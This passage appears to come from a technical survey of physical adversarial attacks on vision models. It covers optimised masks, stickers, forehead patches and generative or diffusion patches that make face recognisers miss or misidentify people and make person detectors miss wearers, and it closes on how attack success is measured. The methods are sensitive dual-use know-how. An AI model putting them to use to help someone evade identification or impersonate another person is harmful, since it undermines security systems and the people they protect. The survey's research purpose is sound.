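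Zolfi and colleagues counted people as well as frames. Their system identified a person only if it recognised them in seven out of ten consecutive frames. It missed 29 of the 30 people wearing the fabric mask, and at most five wearing any control mask. The control mask showing a stranger's lower face cut the number of recognised frames by more than half but concealed few people, because one good stretch of video was enough to identify them.

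To separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the face, the researchers digitally painted a blue mask over the optimised one in the recorded video. Recognition rose from 5.72% to 57.3%, close to the rate for a real blue mask. Using one mask for everybody weakened the attack only slightly. In digital tests, a mask made for a single person lowered the average similarity by about 0.1 more than the universal one. Tong and colleagues likewise found that a patterned mask kept most of its effect on FaceNet when it had to work for twenty faces.

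The high rates for the ordinary stickers should be read with more caution. In digital tests on 1,000 photographs, the best of three stickers fooled FaceNet 76.26% of the time, CosFace 69.82% and SphereFace 64.08%. A physical test would normally give lower rates, but the rate was above 82% for all nine wearers. Wei and colleagues describe these nine as some of their subjects, and the nine may have been people for whom the search had already found a good sticker position.

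### Where on the face a patch works

Wei and colleagues tried every permitted position of one sticker on 2,000 photographs and found that the successful positions usually formed clusters. The attack can therefore still work when the sticker is placed slightly off target. The clustering also speeds up the search, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly keeps the best of a group of candidate positions and angles and tries points near them. Against FaceNet, this search needed an average of 478 queries per successful attack. Trying every position at 30 angles took 11,640 queries and raised the success rate only from 76.26% to 79.52%. No position worked with that sticker on the remaining fifth of faces.

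For a sticker with a fixed pattern, no region of the face was clearly best. The area between the eyebrows accounted for about a quarter of the successes and the chin for 11 to 15%. The success of optimised patterns depends more on how close they are to the eyes. When Komkov and Petiushko let the optimiser change the position of the hat sticker, the sticker always moved down towards the eyes. Pautov and colleagues also had better results near the eyes, and their nose patch did not work when printed.

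Optimised patterns tend to resemble the part of the face they cover. The hat stickers came to look like raised eyebrows, and the fabric mask looked like the lower half of a man's face even when Zolfi and colleagues trained it only on women. In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) saw the same effect in small patches. A patch beside an eye came to look like a differently shaped eye, and one on an eyebrow came to look like a different eyebrow. They suggest that the patch misleads the recogniser about the shape of that feature. Such a pattern worked only near the place they had computed it for.

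Choosing a pattern first and a position afterwards, or the reverse, can therefore miss the best combination. The 2022 method searches for both together. To avoid searching over thousands of pixels, it computes the pattern from several surrogate recognisers and queries the target only to adjust the position, the step size and the weight of each surrogate. Its best success rate was 96.65%, with 11 queries on average, compared with 478 for the sticker attack. However, it does most of its computation on the surrogates, which the sticker attack doesn't use.

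### Building a pattern from similarity scores

An attacker without access to gradients has to rely on the model's outputs. Sharif and colleagues tried this in 2016 on Face++, a commercial service that returned its three most likely identities with confidence scores. They started with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses and repeatedly moved the group towards whichever pair had scored best. All four impersonations they attempted succeeded, taking an average of between 25 and 134 queries each. However, the service had to distinguish only ten people, and the glasses existed only as digital images.

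In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) build a complete pattern from similarity scores. Their method, GaP (Gaussian Patch), produces a greyscale, left-right symmetric rectangle for the forehead. It adds soft elliptical spots called Gaussian blobs instead of changing pixels one at a time. A few numbers set each blob's strength, centre, spread and rotation.

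The search starts with a blank patch and two photographs of the same person. In each round, the program generates a batch of random blobs and adds each one separately to the current patch to make a candidate. It pastes each candidate onto both photographs, compares each patched photograph with both clean ones, and adds up the four similarities. The candidate with the lowest total becomes the new patch, and the next round adds to it.

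Each round's best candidate replaces the current patch even if the candidate is slightly worse, so the program separately stores the best patch found so far. It also restarts from a blank patch at regular intervals, because an early choice can lead to a pattern that adding another blob can't improve. Without these restarts, the success rate against ArcFace fell from 80.7% to 58.0%.

Kaznacheev and colleagues report about 10,000 queries in their abstract and about 20,000 in the caption of their main plot, with 32 queries per round. They do not give the number of blobs per round. They define a query as a comparison of two images, and each candidate needs four comparisons, so 32 queries would be enough for only eight candidates. If they instead counted one query per candidate, the number of comparisons would be four times the reported number of queries.

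They optimised the patch on ArcFace and then tried it on FaceNet, which the search had never queried. Success here means that the similarity between a patched face and the person's other photograph fell below the threshold. On photographs from LFW, a standard collection of faces, the rates were:

| Forehead patch | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
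| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

GaP fooled the unseen FaceNet more often than ArcFace, but mostly because FaceNet is easily disturbed by any foreign forehead, rather than because the optimisation transferred well. A strip of somebody else's forehead, with no optimisation, already fooled FaceNet 68.2% of the time. The search added about 18 points there, compared with 75 on ArcFace.

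The same problem affects the physical test, in which ten people walked towards a camera wearing the patch. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92 to 99%, depending on the lighting and the database. Nobody wore the strip of another person's forehead for comparison, so it is unknown how much the optimised pattern contributed to the FaceNet rate.

GaP restricts its patches to symmetric greyscale patterns, and both restrictions raised its success rate on ArcFace. The rate fell to 70.1% when colour was allowed and to 65.4% when the symmetry was dropped. The best possible colour patch can't be worse than the best greyscale one, since grey is also a colour. Restricting the options probably helps because the attacker can cover more of them with a limited number of queries. An attacker with gradients might not see the same benefit.

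Kaznacheev and colleagues describe GaP as universal, but the published algorithm uses photographs of a single person and does not average over other wearers. Their comparison with the ordinary sticker is also unreliable. They credit the sticker with 72.93% against SphereFace on LFW, but that was its result on the CelebA dataset, and its LFW result was 64.08%. The success criteria also differed, since the sticker had to make a different identity the most likely one, while GaP only had to push a similarity score below a threshold.

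### Make-up, projected light and face paint

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes stickers, infrared light and projections with the same masking formula. This is possible because the formula's mask can cover the whole face, whereas a patch is confined to one region.

The region a patch covers matters more than its material. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) display a pattern on a phone that the user holds near the mouth. Although the phone emits light, this is a patch attack because the pattern stays inside the screen. Five volunteers tested it on a commercial face-recognition camera. The version with the smoothness penalty succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 48% for the version without it, although the researchers had expected a screen to make the penalty unnecessary.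 The pattern from Zolfi and colleagues had a 28% success rate on the same phone. That result is weak evidence about the fabric mask, which wraps around the face and covers much more of it.

A projector that lights the whole face, or a 3D-printed mask that covers it, falls outside the definition. Make-up can fall inside or outside it. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) mentions an impersonation attack that uses lipstick, which stays in one small region, but its own method paints stripes or chevrons across the face. The optimiser adjusts only the width, angle and colours of the stripes, whereas the fabric mask has 60 × 112 × 3 = 20,160 adjustable values. The method also blends the pattern into the photograph at 40% opacity, so 60% of each original colour value remains, while a patch replaces the original entirely.

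Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted the faces of 20 people and took 1,120 photographs, some without paint for comparison. Ten recognisers averaged 99.5% accuracy on unpainted faces, 94.9% on faces with a random pattern and 80.2% on faces with the best optimised pattern. In earlier simulations with an image generator, the same optimised pattern had cut accuracy to 26.2%.

The recognition rates for the fabric mask (5.72%) and the paint (80.2%) come from different tests, so the paint's higher rate does not establish that it is a much weaker attack. The mask's rate comes from the one model on which Zolfi and colleagues had optimised it, while the paint's is an average over ten models, nine of which were not used to optimise the pattern. The painted participants also posed for high-quality photographs in consistent light, whereas the mask wearers walked past a surveillance camera that recognised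 them in only three quarters of frames even without a mask. A fair comparison would test the paint against other whole-face methods, on the same recognisers and under the same camera.

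## Patches made with generative models

The Gaussian blobs of Kaznacheev and colleagues and the painted stripes of Borsukiewicz and colleagues replace thousands of pixel values with a few adjustable numbers. A generative model offers a similar economy without anyone having to design the shapes. After training on photographs, it turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a realistic picture. In most generative attacks, the attacker keeps the adversarial loss of a pixel attack but searches for the latent vector whose picture makes the best patch:

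minimise over z: E[ L(f(A(G(z), x, t))) ] + λ · TV(G(z))

G is the generator, whose weights stay fixed, and z is the latent vector. The set of all latent vectors is the latent space. The rest of the notation is the same as for detectors, with G(z) replacing the patch p. The attacker can therefore use only patches that the generator can produce.

### Searching through a generator

Back-propagation now runs one stage further, from the patch back through the generator to z. Suppose a patch has three pixels and the generator has one latent number, with G(z) = (0.2 + 0.5z, 0.8 − 0.3z, 0.4 + 0.1z). At z = 0, the pixels are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. If the loss has gradients of −2, 1 and 1 for these pixels, an attack that changes the pixels directly would raise the first and lower the other two. The gradient for z is 0.5 × (−2) − 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = −1.2, so the optimiser raises z, say to 0.12. The pixels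 become 0.26, 0.764 and 0.412, and the loss falls by about 0.14. The third pixel moves in the wrong direction because this generator can't raise the first pixel without raising the third.

A smaller group of attacks trains the generator itself, adjusting its weights with the same kind of adversarial loss until its outputs fool the target model. The trained network can then produce a patch in a single pass, without a new search. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) lists one such network, AAPGNet, from 2023. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a network to output a vector, which the attack adds to the latent representation of an image inside a ready-made image generator. Training doesn't change the image generator, so it keeps its ability to produce realistic pictures.

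The boundary between generative patches and pixel optimisation is not sharp, but a workable test is whether a network trained on pictures determines which patches are possible. The Gaussian blobs fail this test because a fixed formula draws them. The clothing in *AdvTiles* (2026) also fails because it is an optimised arrangement of tiles, although it looks like ordinary camouflage. *DiffAttack* (2026) searches a generator's latent space, but it edits the entire face, so it is not a patch attack.

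### GenAP and the pixel attacks it competed with

Most generative attacks aim to make patches that people won't notice. Xiao and colleagues instead used a generator to make patches transfer to face recognisers that the attacker can't access or query. They compared their method, GenAP, with pixel attacks they call TAP (transferable adversarial patch). All the attacks used the same loss and mask, which was shaped like an eyeglass frame.

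TAP-MIM, the simplest pixel attack, updates the patch with momentum, so each step follows a running total of gradients rather than only the latest one. To reduce overfitting, TAP-TIDIM also randomly transforms the image before each gradient calculation and blurs the gradient before adding it to the total. The patch starts as the attacker's own face, and each colour value can change by at most 40 out of 255. TAP-TIDIMv2, a variant for impersonation, starts from the target person's face instead.

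GenAP starts with a random latent vector for StyleGAN2, a generator trained on photographs of faces. In each round, the program generates a complete face, cuts out the part under the eyeglass mask and pastes it onto the attacker's photograph. It then computes the surrogate's loss and uses the gradient to update the latent vector. GenAP does not limit how much the pixels may differ from the attacker's own face. Another version, GenAP-DI, also applies random transformations.

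The researchers used 400 pairs of photographs of the same person for dodging and 400 pairs showing different people for impersonation, from each of two datasets. The table gives verification results on one of the datasets, CelebA-HQ, for patches computed on ArcFace. Face++ and Aliyun are commercial services.

| Goal | Attack | ArcFace (known) | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
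| Dodging | TAP-MIM | 98.75% | 18.00% | 64.75% | 0.00% | 18.00% |
| Dodging | TAP-TIDIM | 100% | 29.75% | 70.50% | 16.25% | 73.50% |
| Dodging | GenAP | 99.75% | 61.00% | 93.75% | 79.75% | 99.00% |
| Impersonation | Target's face region pasted on | 47.25% | 37.00% | 30.00% | 24.25% | 9.00% |
| Impersonation | TAP-TIDIM | 100% | 36.75% | 27.25% | 19.00% | 6.50% |
| Impersonation | TAP-TIDIMv2 | 100% | 49.75% | 34.25% | 25.25% | 7.50% |
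| Impersonation | GenAP | 100% | 58.25% | 46.25% | 34.25% | 17.00% |

GenAP and TAP-TIDIM perform almost equally on the known model, but on CosFace GenAP's dodging rate is 61.0%, about twice TAP-TIDIM's 29.75%. Random transformations helped the pixel attack but not GenAP, whose dodging rate on CosFace fell to 50.5% when they were added (GenAP-DI). The generator may already prevent most of the overfitting that such transformations are meant to reduce.

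The dodging comparison probably overstates how much the search contributes. With a limit of 40, a TAP patch keeps much of the wearer's own appearance under the mask, while GenAP can replace it with features from a different face. Some of the gain may come from that replacement alone, as with the unoptimised strip of another person's forehead that Kaznacheev and colleagues tried on FaceNet. Xiao and colleagues did not run a similar control for dodging.

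The impersonation tests included a baseline that pasted the corresponding region of the target's face onto the attacker. This baseline beat TAP-TIDIM, which optimises the patch's pixels on ArcFace, on all four unseen systems. GenAP beat the pasted region by 21 points on CosFace and by 8 to 16 points on the other three, which is better evidence that its latent search helps than its lead over TAP-TIDIM. That lead also depends on where the pixel attack starts. Starting TAP-TIDIM from the target's face raised its success rate on CosFace from 36.75% to 49.75%, which closed 13 of the 21.5 points between it and GenAP.

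GenAP was not the strongest attack with every surrogate. When the researchers computed impersonation patches on FaceNet, again with CelebA-HQ photographs, TAP-TIDIMv2 fooled ArcFace 30.0% of the time and CosFace 33.0%, compared with 27.5% and 24.5% for GenAP and 18.0% and 22.0% for TAP-TIDIM. The pasted region did better than all three, at 47.25% and 37.0%. On FaceNet itself, GenAP succeeded 90.25% of the time, compared with 97.75% for both pixel attacks.

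Xiao and colleagues also measured the similarity between a volunteer wearing printed frames and three targets on CosFace and FaceNet. GenAP-DI gave a higher average similarity than TAP-TIDIMv2 in five of the six cases. This is only weak evidence because the test used one wearer and reported no success rates.

### Why a smaller search can transfer better

Any image a generator can produce could also be produced by optimising the pixels directly. If both searches find their best patch and have no other limits, the generated patch therefore can't beat the pixel patch on the model used for optimisation. This argument doesn't apply to an unseen model, because neither search optimises the patch against it.

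Suppose an attacker wants to evade two face recognisers, both with a match threshold of 0.3, but can compute gradients on only one. A noisy pattern lowers the wearer's similarity to their own record to 0.05 on the known model but only to 0.50 on the unseen one. A face-like pattern lowers it to 0.20 on the known model and 0.25 on the unseen one. A search over pixels selects the noisy pattern because it scores lower on the known model, and the attack fails on the unseen one. A search over the latent space of a face generator can't produce the noisy pattern, so it finds the face-like one, which evades both models.

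Xiao and colleagues saw signs of this kind of overfitting when they varied the limit on pixel changes in TAP-TIDIM. As they raised the limit, impersonation success on unseen models rose until the limit reached about 40, then fell. A larger limit allows every patch that a smaller one does, so the decline means that the optimiser was choosing patches that suited the surrogate but not the other models. The researchers therefore used a limit of 40 in the main comparison, for both impersonation and dodging. They had found this value in impersonation tests on 200 pairs from the other dataset, LFW, so the best limit for dodging could be different.

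Restricting the search is not enough on its own. The researchers swapped the generator and repeated the impersonation attack from ArcFace:

| Generator | ArcFace (known) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 trained on faces | 100% | 58.25% | 46.25% |
| StyleGAN2 trained on cars | 98.50% | 9.50% | 10.75% |
| StyleGAN2 with random weights | 26.25% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| ProGAN trained on faces | 67.50% | 23.75% | 21.25% |

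Patches from the car generator worked almost perfectly on the known model but transferred far worse than ordinary pixel patches. Different recognisers all have to use the eyes and eyebrows to tell people apart, so a false eyebrow is likely to affect them in similar ways. Recognising faces doesn't require any particular response to car parts, so those responses can differ between models, and the optimiser probably exploited ones peculiar to ArcFace.

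ProGAN, an older face generator, did poorly even on the known model, so using a generator that produces faces does not guarantee success. The search must also be able to reach a suitable picture. In Z, the most basic of StyleGAN2's latent spaces, the attack succeeded 41.75% of the time on ArcFace, the known model, and 11.25% of the time when transferred to CosFace. In W+, which has many more adjustable numbers, these rates rose to 100% and 57.5%. A latent space that is too small can therefore limit both the attack on the known model and its transfer to other models.

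### A GAN that draws dogs

Attacks on detectors usually use a generator to make the patch look natural. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, wanted a pattern that would pass as an ordinary picture on a T-shirt. They mainly used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), meaning a generator trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its pictures from real ones. They fixed the subject as a dog and optimised the 120 latent numbers that determine which dog appears. The resulting patch has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 colour values, so the search adjusts about 400 times fewer numbers than a pixel attack at the same resolution.

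The attack minimizes the highest product of objectness and "person" score in each image, plus a smoothness penalty. To keep the picture realistic, it clips every latent value to the range from −τ to τ. BigGAN was trained on latent values from a standard normal distribution, in which only about one in 16,000 lies beyond ±4. Values far outside that range did not occur in training, and the generated pictures tend to degrade there. The default of τ = 50 used by Hu and colleagues is therefore a loose limit.

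The GAN patch of Hu and colleagues hid people well from YOLOv4-tiny. It lowered mAP from 100% to 8.67%, with the detector's own output on clean images as the reference, while a plain grey patch lowered it to 64.74%. But the pixel patch that Thys and colleagues had computed on YOLOv2 lowered it to 3.25%. Hu and colleagues made a separate GAN patch for each of six detectors, including YOLOv2, and the pixel patch was stronger on all six, although it had to transfer to the other five and each GAN patch was tested on the detector it was made for.

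### Diffusion patches

Many later attacks replace the GAN with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes the noise in steps, often guided by a text prompt. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. These attacks differ mainly in where the attacker interferes in this process.

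Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, describe their attack as the first to use diffusion for naturalistic patches against detectors. It begins with a picture generated from a prompt, for example of a dog. In each round, the program adds noise to about the halfway level, removes it in three steps under the same prompt, pastes the result onto photographs of people and computes the detector's loss. It then uses the gradient to update the picture as it was before the noise was added. The method resembles pixel optimisation because it repeatedly edits one picture instead of looking for a better starting vector, but every edit passes through the denoiser, which pulls the picture back towards a realistic dog.

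When the noise was below about 30% of the full range, the results resembled those of the GAN attack. Above about 70%, the denoiser replaced so much of the picture that hardly any gradient reached the optimiser.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, trained their own diffusion model on about 5,000 pictures of cats. Their latent diffusion patch optimises the distribution of the starting noise. The noise is μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise, and the optimiser adjusts the mean μ and the spread σ. A penalty keeps both near the values the model expects, which are 0 and 1. In its standard form it is:

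KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

The penalty is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 0.5 when μ rises to 1. The formula in the paper has μ instead of μ², presumably by mistake, since the penalty would then keep falling as μ became more negative. In the researchers' tests with printed patches, the detector often labelled the patch itself as a cat, so the picture kept features that a detector associates with cats.

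The table below compares the three methods by mAP on the INRIA photographs, where lower values mean stronger attacks. Each generative patch was tested on the detector it was computed on, while the pixel patch, by Thys and colleagues, was computed only on YOLOv2.

| Detector | Pixel patch | GAN patch | Re-noised dog or other picture | Latent diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.13% | 12.06% | 11.62% | 11.73% |
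| YOLOv3 | 22.51% | 34.93% | 28.53% | 31.96% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74% | 10.02% | 8.31% | 13.76% |
| YOLOv4 | 12.89% | 22.63% | 14.47% | 19.34% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.25% | 8.67% | 8.45% | 15.48% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41% | 42.47% | 37.81% | not given |

Lin and colleagues' patches beat the GAN patches on every detector in the table, though sometimes by very little. They also beat the pixel patch on YOLOv3-tiny and Faster R-CNN, but the pixel patch was at a disadvantage there because it was not made to attack those models. YOLOv2 was the only detector that both the pixel patch and the generative patches were made to attack, and on it the pixel patch was far stronger than all three generative ones.

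The last column is less reliable than the others. Chen and colleagues give 19.34% for YOLOv4 in one place and 26.34% in another, and the second figure would make their patch weaker than the GAN patch. Their figures for the pixel and GAN patches match those of Hu and colleagues to two decimal places, so Chen and colleagues probably copied these figures instead of repeating the tests.

#### AdvLogo

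Miao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AdvLogo*, start from the idea that some of the pictures people would call a dog also disrupt a detector. Their method uses Stable Diffusion with the prompt "a dog, 8k" and changes two of its inputs, one of which is the starting noise. Editing the noise directly spoiled the picture, so they apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites the noise as a sum of waves, and change the strengths of the waves within a limit. Each wave extends over the whole noise pattern, so a small change is spread out instead of concentrated in a few places.

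The second input AdvLogo changes is the empty prompt. At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one, then exaggerates the difference between them to follow the user's prompt more closely. AdvLogo optimises the numbers that represent the empty prompt in the first denoising step and leaves the user's prompt unchanged. For patches computed on YOLOv2, changing the empty prompt as well as the noise lowered mAP on YOLOv2 only from 39.82% to 37.60%, but lowered the average mAP on six unseen detectors from 55.42% to 44.13%.

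In tests by Miao and colleagues, a pixel patch was stronger than AdvLogo on all seven detectors when each patch attacked the model it had been computed on. The gap was smallest on YOLOv5, where the pixel patch reduced mAP to 13.39% and AdvLogo to 18.66%, and largest on SSD, where the figures were 15.10% and 48.02%. AdvLogo's natural appearance may not explain the whole gap, because its gradients are also approximate. To save memory, it treats the noise predictions after the first step as constants when it computes them. Results were closer on unseen detectors, where AdvLogo patches transferred better than pixel patches from three of the seven surrogates and worse from the other four.

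AdvLogo also beat the GAN patch on every known detector, but the GAN patch did much worse in this comparison than in its original paper. It left YOLOv4-tiny with an mAP of 57.58%, compared with the 8.67% that Hu and colleagues report for the same detector and photographs. Differences in patch size and training may explain the gap, but until the cause is known, AdvLogo's advantage remains uncertain.

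#### BadPatch

*BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) lets the attacker choose the image that the patch will resemble. The method first runs the diffusion process backwards from this reference image to find noise that would reproduce it. This inversion is inexact, so the method also adjusts the empty prompt at each step until the model reconstructs the image almost perfectly. The attack then changes the noise within a fixed limit and leaves the adjusted prompts unchanged, which keeps the patch close to the original image.

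BadPatch starts denoising from the halfway point, using 25 steps instead of 50, because over the full 50 steps small changes in the noise caused large changes in the image, which often lost its original meaning. A mask restricts the changes to the main figure, so a patch can have an irregular outline. The loss averages the confidence of all the boxes that overlap a person, rather than using only the highest.

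On YOLOv4-tiny, BadPatch had an attack success rate of 79.1%. The reference image reached 36.9% without optimisation, so optimisation added about 42 points. A grey patch reached 30.0%. The GAN patch was almost as strong as BadPatch, at 78.9%. Both beat T-SEA, a pixel attack computed on the same detector, which reached 56.8%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their natural patches rival or surpass unnatural ones, but they do not compare BadPatch with an ordinary pixel patch computed on YOLOv4-tiny, the baseline it would have to match. T-SEA is designed to transfer to unseen models, so it is not the strongest pixel attack on a known one. The patch of Thys and colleagues was computed on YOLOv2, though it still reached 69.0% on YOLOv4-tiny.

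#### Generative patches in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended latent search to attackers who can't access the target model's gradients. *SAP-DIFF* (2025) describes an impersonation attack on face recognisers that updates a diffusion model's latent representation after each round of queries. The attack also disrupts the diffusion model's attention mechanism so that the patch doesn't reproduce features of the wearer's own face. For detectors, *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes *Patch of Invisibility* as an earlier black-box attack that uses a generative model to make natural-looking, printable patches. A generator suits this setting because it is easier to work out by trial and error how to adjust 120 latent values than 49,152 pixel values.

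Other researchers have loosened the generator's restrictions. *UV-Attack* (2025), an attack through clothing, stops exaggerating the difference between prompted and unprompted predictions and changes the starting point of the diffusion process. It succeeds more often in physical tests, which the paper attributes to searching larger and less familiar parts of the latent space. *AdvTiles* mentions a 2026 attack that optimises the class input of a diffusion model, making patches stronger and more natural-looking, but notes that such patches still cover only a small part of the body.

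### Does a natural look cost strength?

Hu and colleagues call the trade-off between naturalness and attack performance inevitable. They argue that detectors trained on large collections of ordinary pictures learn to ignore the variations in them, so a patch that looks more like an ordinary picture is closer to what the detector has learned to ignore. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) gives a related reason, that requiring patches to look natural leaves fewer patterns to choose from. Its experiments don't test this, because its own patches did not have to look natural.

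Tests within a single method support the trade-off between naturalness and strength. Hu and colleagues made five patches with different ranges of latent numbers and asked ten people to rank them. The less natural patches were generally stronger. Wang and colleagues ran BadPatch a second time on its own output. Against YOLOv5, this raised the success rate from 65.6% to 69.9%, while the score for similarity to the original picture fell from 73.2% to 60.0%. These tests are more informative than comparisons between papers because the generator, the loss and the detector stay the same.

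The amount of attack strength lost by making a patch look natural varies a great deal, however. When Lin and colleagues removed the text prompt after generating the first picture, the patch lost its natural look, but mAP on YOLOv4-tiny fell only from 8.45% to 8.21%. Keeping the prompt but changing its subject from a dog to a car lowered mAP further, to 7.75%. Their patches also beat the GAN patches in both strength and appearance on the known detectors, so the GAN patches were not the best available compromise.

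Natural-looking patches may be weaker partly because of the particular generator used to make them. When Hu and colleagues replaced BigGAN with a StyleGAN2 model of anime faces, mAP on YOLOv4-tiny was between 34% and 40%, compared with 8.67% for the dog patch. Anime faces are hardly more natural than dogs, so naturalness doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also suspect that the GAN's latent space is too limited to contain a patch that withstands all their transformations together, including rotation, creases and blur. When they trained and tested the patch with all of them, mAP was 60.44%.

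How much the restriction weakens an attack also depends on the measure. In the GenAP experiments, it seemed to make no difference on ArcFace, where both families succeeded almost every time. But success rate records only whether the similarity crossed the threshold, so it can't distinguish between two attacks that both cross it with every photograph. On detectors, mAP leaves more room for differences, and pixel patches are usually stronger against known models.

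### How researchers measure naturalness

There is no agreed measure of naturalness, so most studies ask people to judge it. Hu and colleagues showed patches to two groups of 24 people and counted the votes for each patch as natural. The pixel patch of Thys and colleagues received 8.3% of the possible votes, three GAN patches received between 62.5% and 75%, and a photograph of a real dog received 100%.

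Lin and colleagues repeated the exercise with 114 people and found that only 14.03% of votes called the GAN patches natural, compared with 69.29% for their own. They first showed participants examples of what they meant by a naturalistic patch, and they included better pictures from a newer generator. Either choice could have lowered the score of the GAN patches, so such percentages are comparable only within one survey. The 87.3% that Chen and colleagues report for their cats is not comparable with these figures either, because it comes from 30 people who rated pictures on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of voting.

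Automatic scores are easier to repeat, but they measure something slightly different from how natural a patch looks. Miao and colleagues used a model that predicts how attractive people find a picture, and a striking abstract pattern could score well on that. For BadPatch, a language model describes the reference image, and CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, scores how well the patch fits the description. A patch can fit the description "a cartoon dog" even if its colours look wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested defences against both kinds of patch and found that natural patches differ in their overall distribution as images, rather than in a lack of fine detail.

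Survey participants saw the patches as pictures and judged whether they looked natural. The surveys did not test whether a passer-by or a guard would notice someone wearing one. A realistic dog is unremarkable on a T-shirt but would attract attention on a sheet of cardboard held in front of the body. A strip of someone else's eyebrows printed on glasses may look stranger than a coloured pattern.

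## What counts as a successful attack

Two teams can test the same patch on the same photographs and report different success rates, because no standard rule exists for counting successes. Some teams count every object the detector misses, while others leave out objects it already missed without the patch. Teams also set different thresholds for how closely a box must fit an object, and how confident the detector must be, for the object to count as detected.

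### Counting missed objects

Suppose a detector is tested on 100 road signs. It misses 20 of them without a patch, and with the patch it misses the same 20 plus 30 more. In the formulas below, N is the number of objects (here 100), m₀ is the number missed without the patch (20), m₁ is the number missed with it (50), and n is the number found without the patch but missed with it (30).

| Measure | Formula | Result for the 100 signs |
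|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | m₁ / N | 50% |
| ASR over all objects | m₁ / N | 50% |
| Conditional ASR | n / (N − m₀) | 30 / 80 = 37.5% |
| Attack gain | (m₁ − m₀) / N | 30 percentage points |
| Drop in AP | AP without the patch − AP with it | depends on every box and its confidence |

ASR over all objects equals the miss rate if a miss is the only kind of success. In the example, it counts 20 signs as successes even though the detector would have missed them without the patch. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) defines its success rate this way, but it probably has few such cases, because its detectors all had confidence scores above 0.85 on pedestrians in ordinary clothes.

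The conditional formula comes from *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that renders patches onto photographs of real road signs. In one test with results close to the example, Faster R-CNN missed 20.2% of signs without a patch and 50.5% with one. The conditional ASR was 39.2%, and the attack gain was 50.5 − 20.2 = 30.3 points.

Conditional ASR and attack gain don't always change together. If the patch hid 35 signs but also made the detector find 5 of the 20 it used to miss, the gain would still be 30 points, while the conditional ASR would rise to 35 / 80 = 43.75%.

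The choice of measure can change which detector looks weaker. In another test by Hingun and colleagues, the detector YOLOF missed 33.7% of patched signs and DINO missed 32.0%. Without the patch, YOLOF missed 18.5% and DINO 14.1%, so the patch added 15.2 percentage points to YOLOF's miss rate and 17.9 to DINO's.

Conditional ASR requires the same scene with and without the patch, which is easy when software pastes the patch into a photograph. A person who walks past a camera twice never produces exactly the same frames, so physical tests usually have to compare two overall rates, as attack gain does.

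Many patch papers, including those by Thys and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, avoid the problem by using the detector's own output on the clean picture as the list of objects to find. The number missed without the patch is then zero by definition, so the miss rate, conditional ASR and attack gain are all equal. But the test excludes objects the detector missed on the clean picture, so the result doesn't measure how good the detector was without the patch.

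### What average precision measures

Average precision penalises wrong boxes as well as missed objects. To compute it, one sorts the detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list. Precision (P) is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of objects found so far:

P = TP / (TP + FP)

R = TP / (TP + FN)

AP = Σ (R[i+1] − R[i]) · P[i+1]

TP is the number of correct boxes, FP the number of wrong ones, and FN the number of objects not yet found. The sum weights the precision at each step by the increase in recall at that step.

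A patch can halve average precision (AP) without hiding anyone. In a picture of two people, for example, a detector might report two correct boxes without the patch, giving an AP of 1. With the patch, it might report four boxes, which in order of confidence are wrong, correct, wrong and correct. The first correct box raises recall from 0 to 0.5 at a precision of 1/2, and the second raises it from 0.5 to 1 at a precision of 2/4. AP is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

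*Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022), a paper on defences, reports a similar result for a variant of DPatch used against Faster R-CNN on driving-simulator images. The attack cut mAP from 44.67% to 19.33%, but the share of objects that disappeared rose only from 43.72% to 44.89%. Most of the damage came from false boxes, which increased from 0.81 to 7.2 per image. The attack was therefore strong as measured by mAP but almost useless for hiding a car.

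A drop in mAP can come from missed targets, false alarms or misplaced boxes, and reporting these errors separately shows which ones an attack causes. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, makes this point and therefore also reports its patch's miss rate (41.3%) and the number of false boxes per image (1.021).

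### Practical ASR

Cao and colleagues object to mAP for a different reason. It can count a person as missed even when boxes still cover most of that person. This can happen when a single box shrinks to the top of the body, as in the earlier example, or when the patch breaks one box into several fragments.

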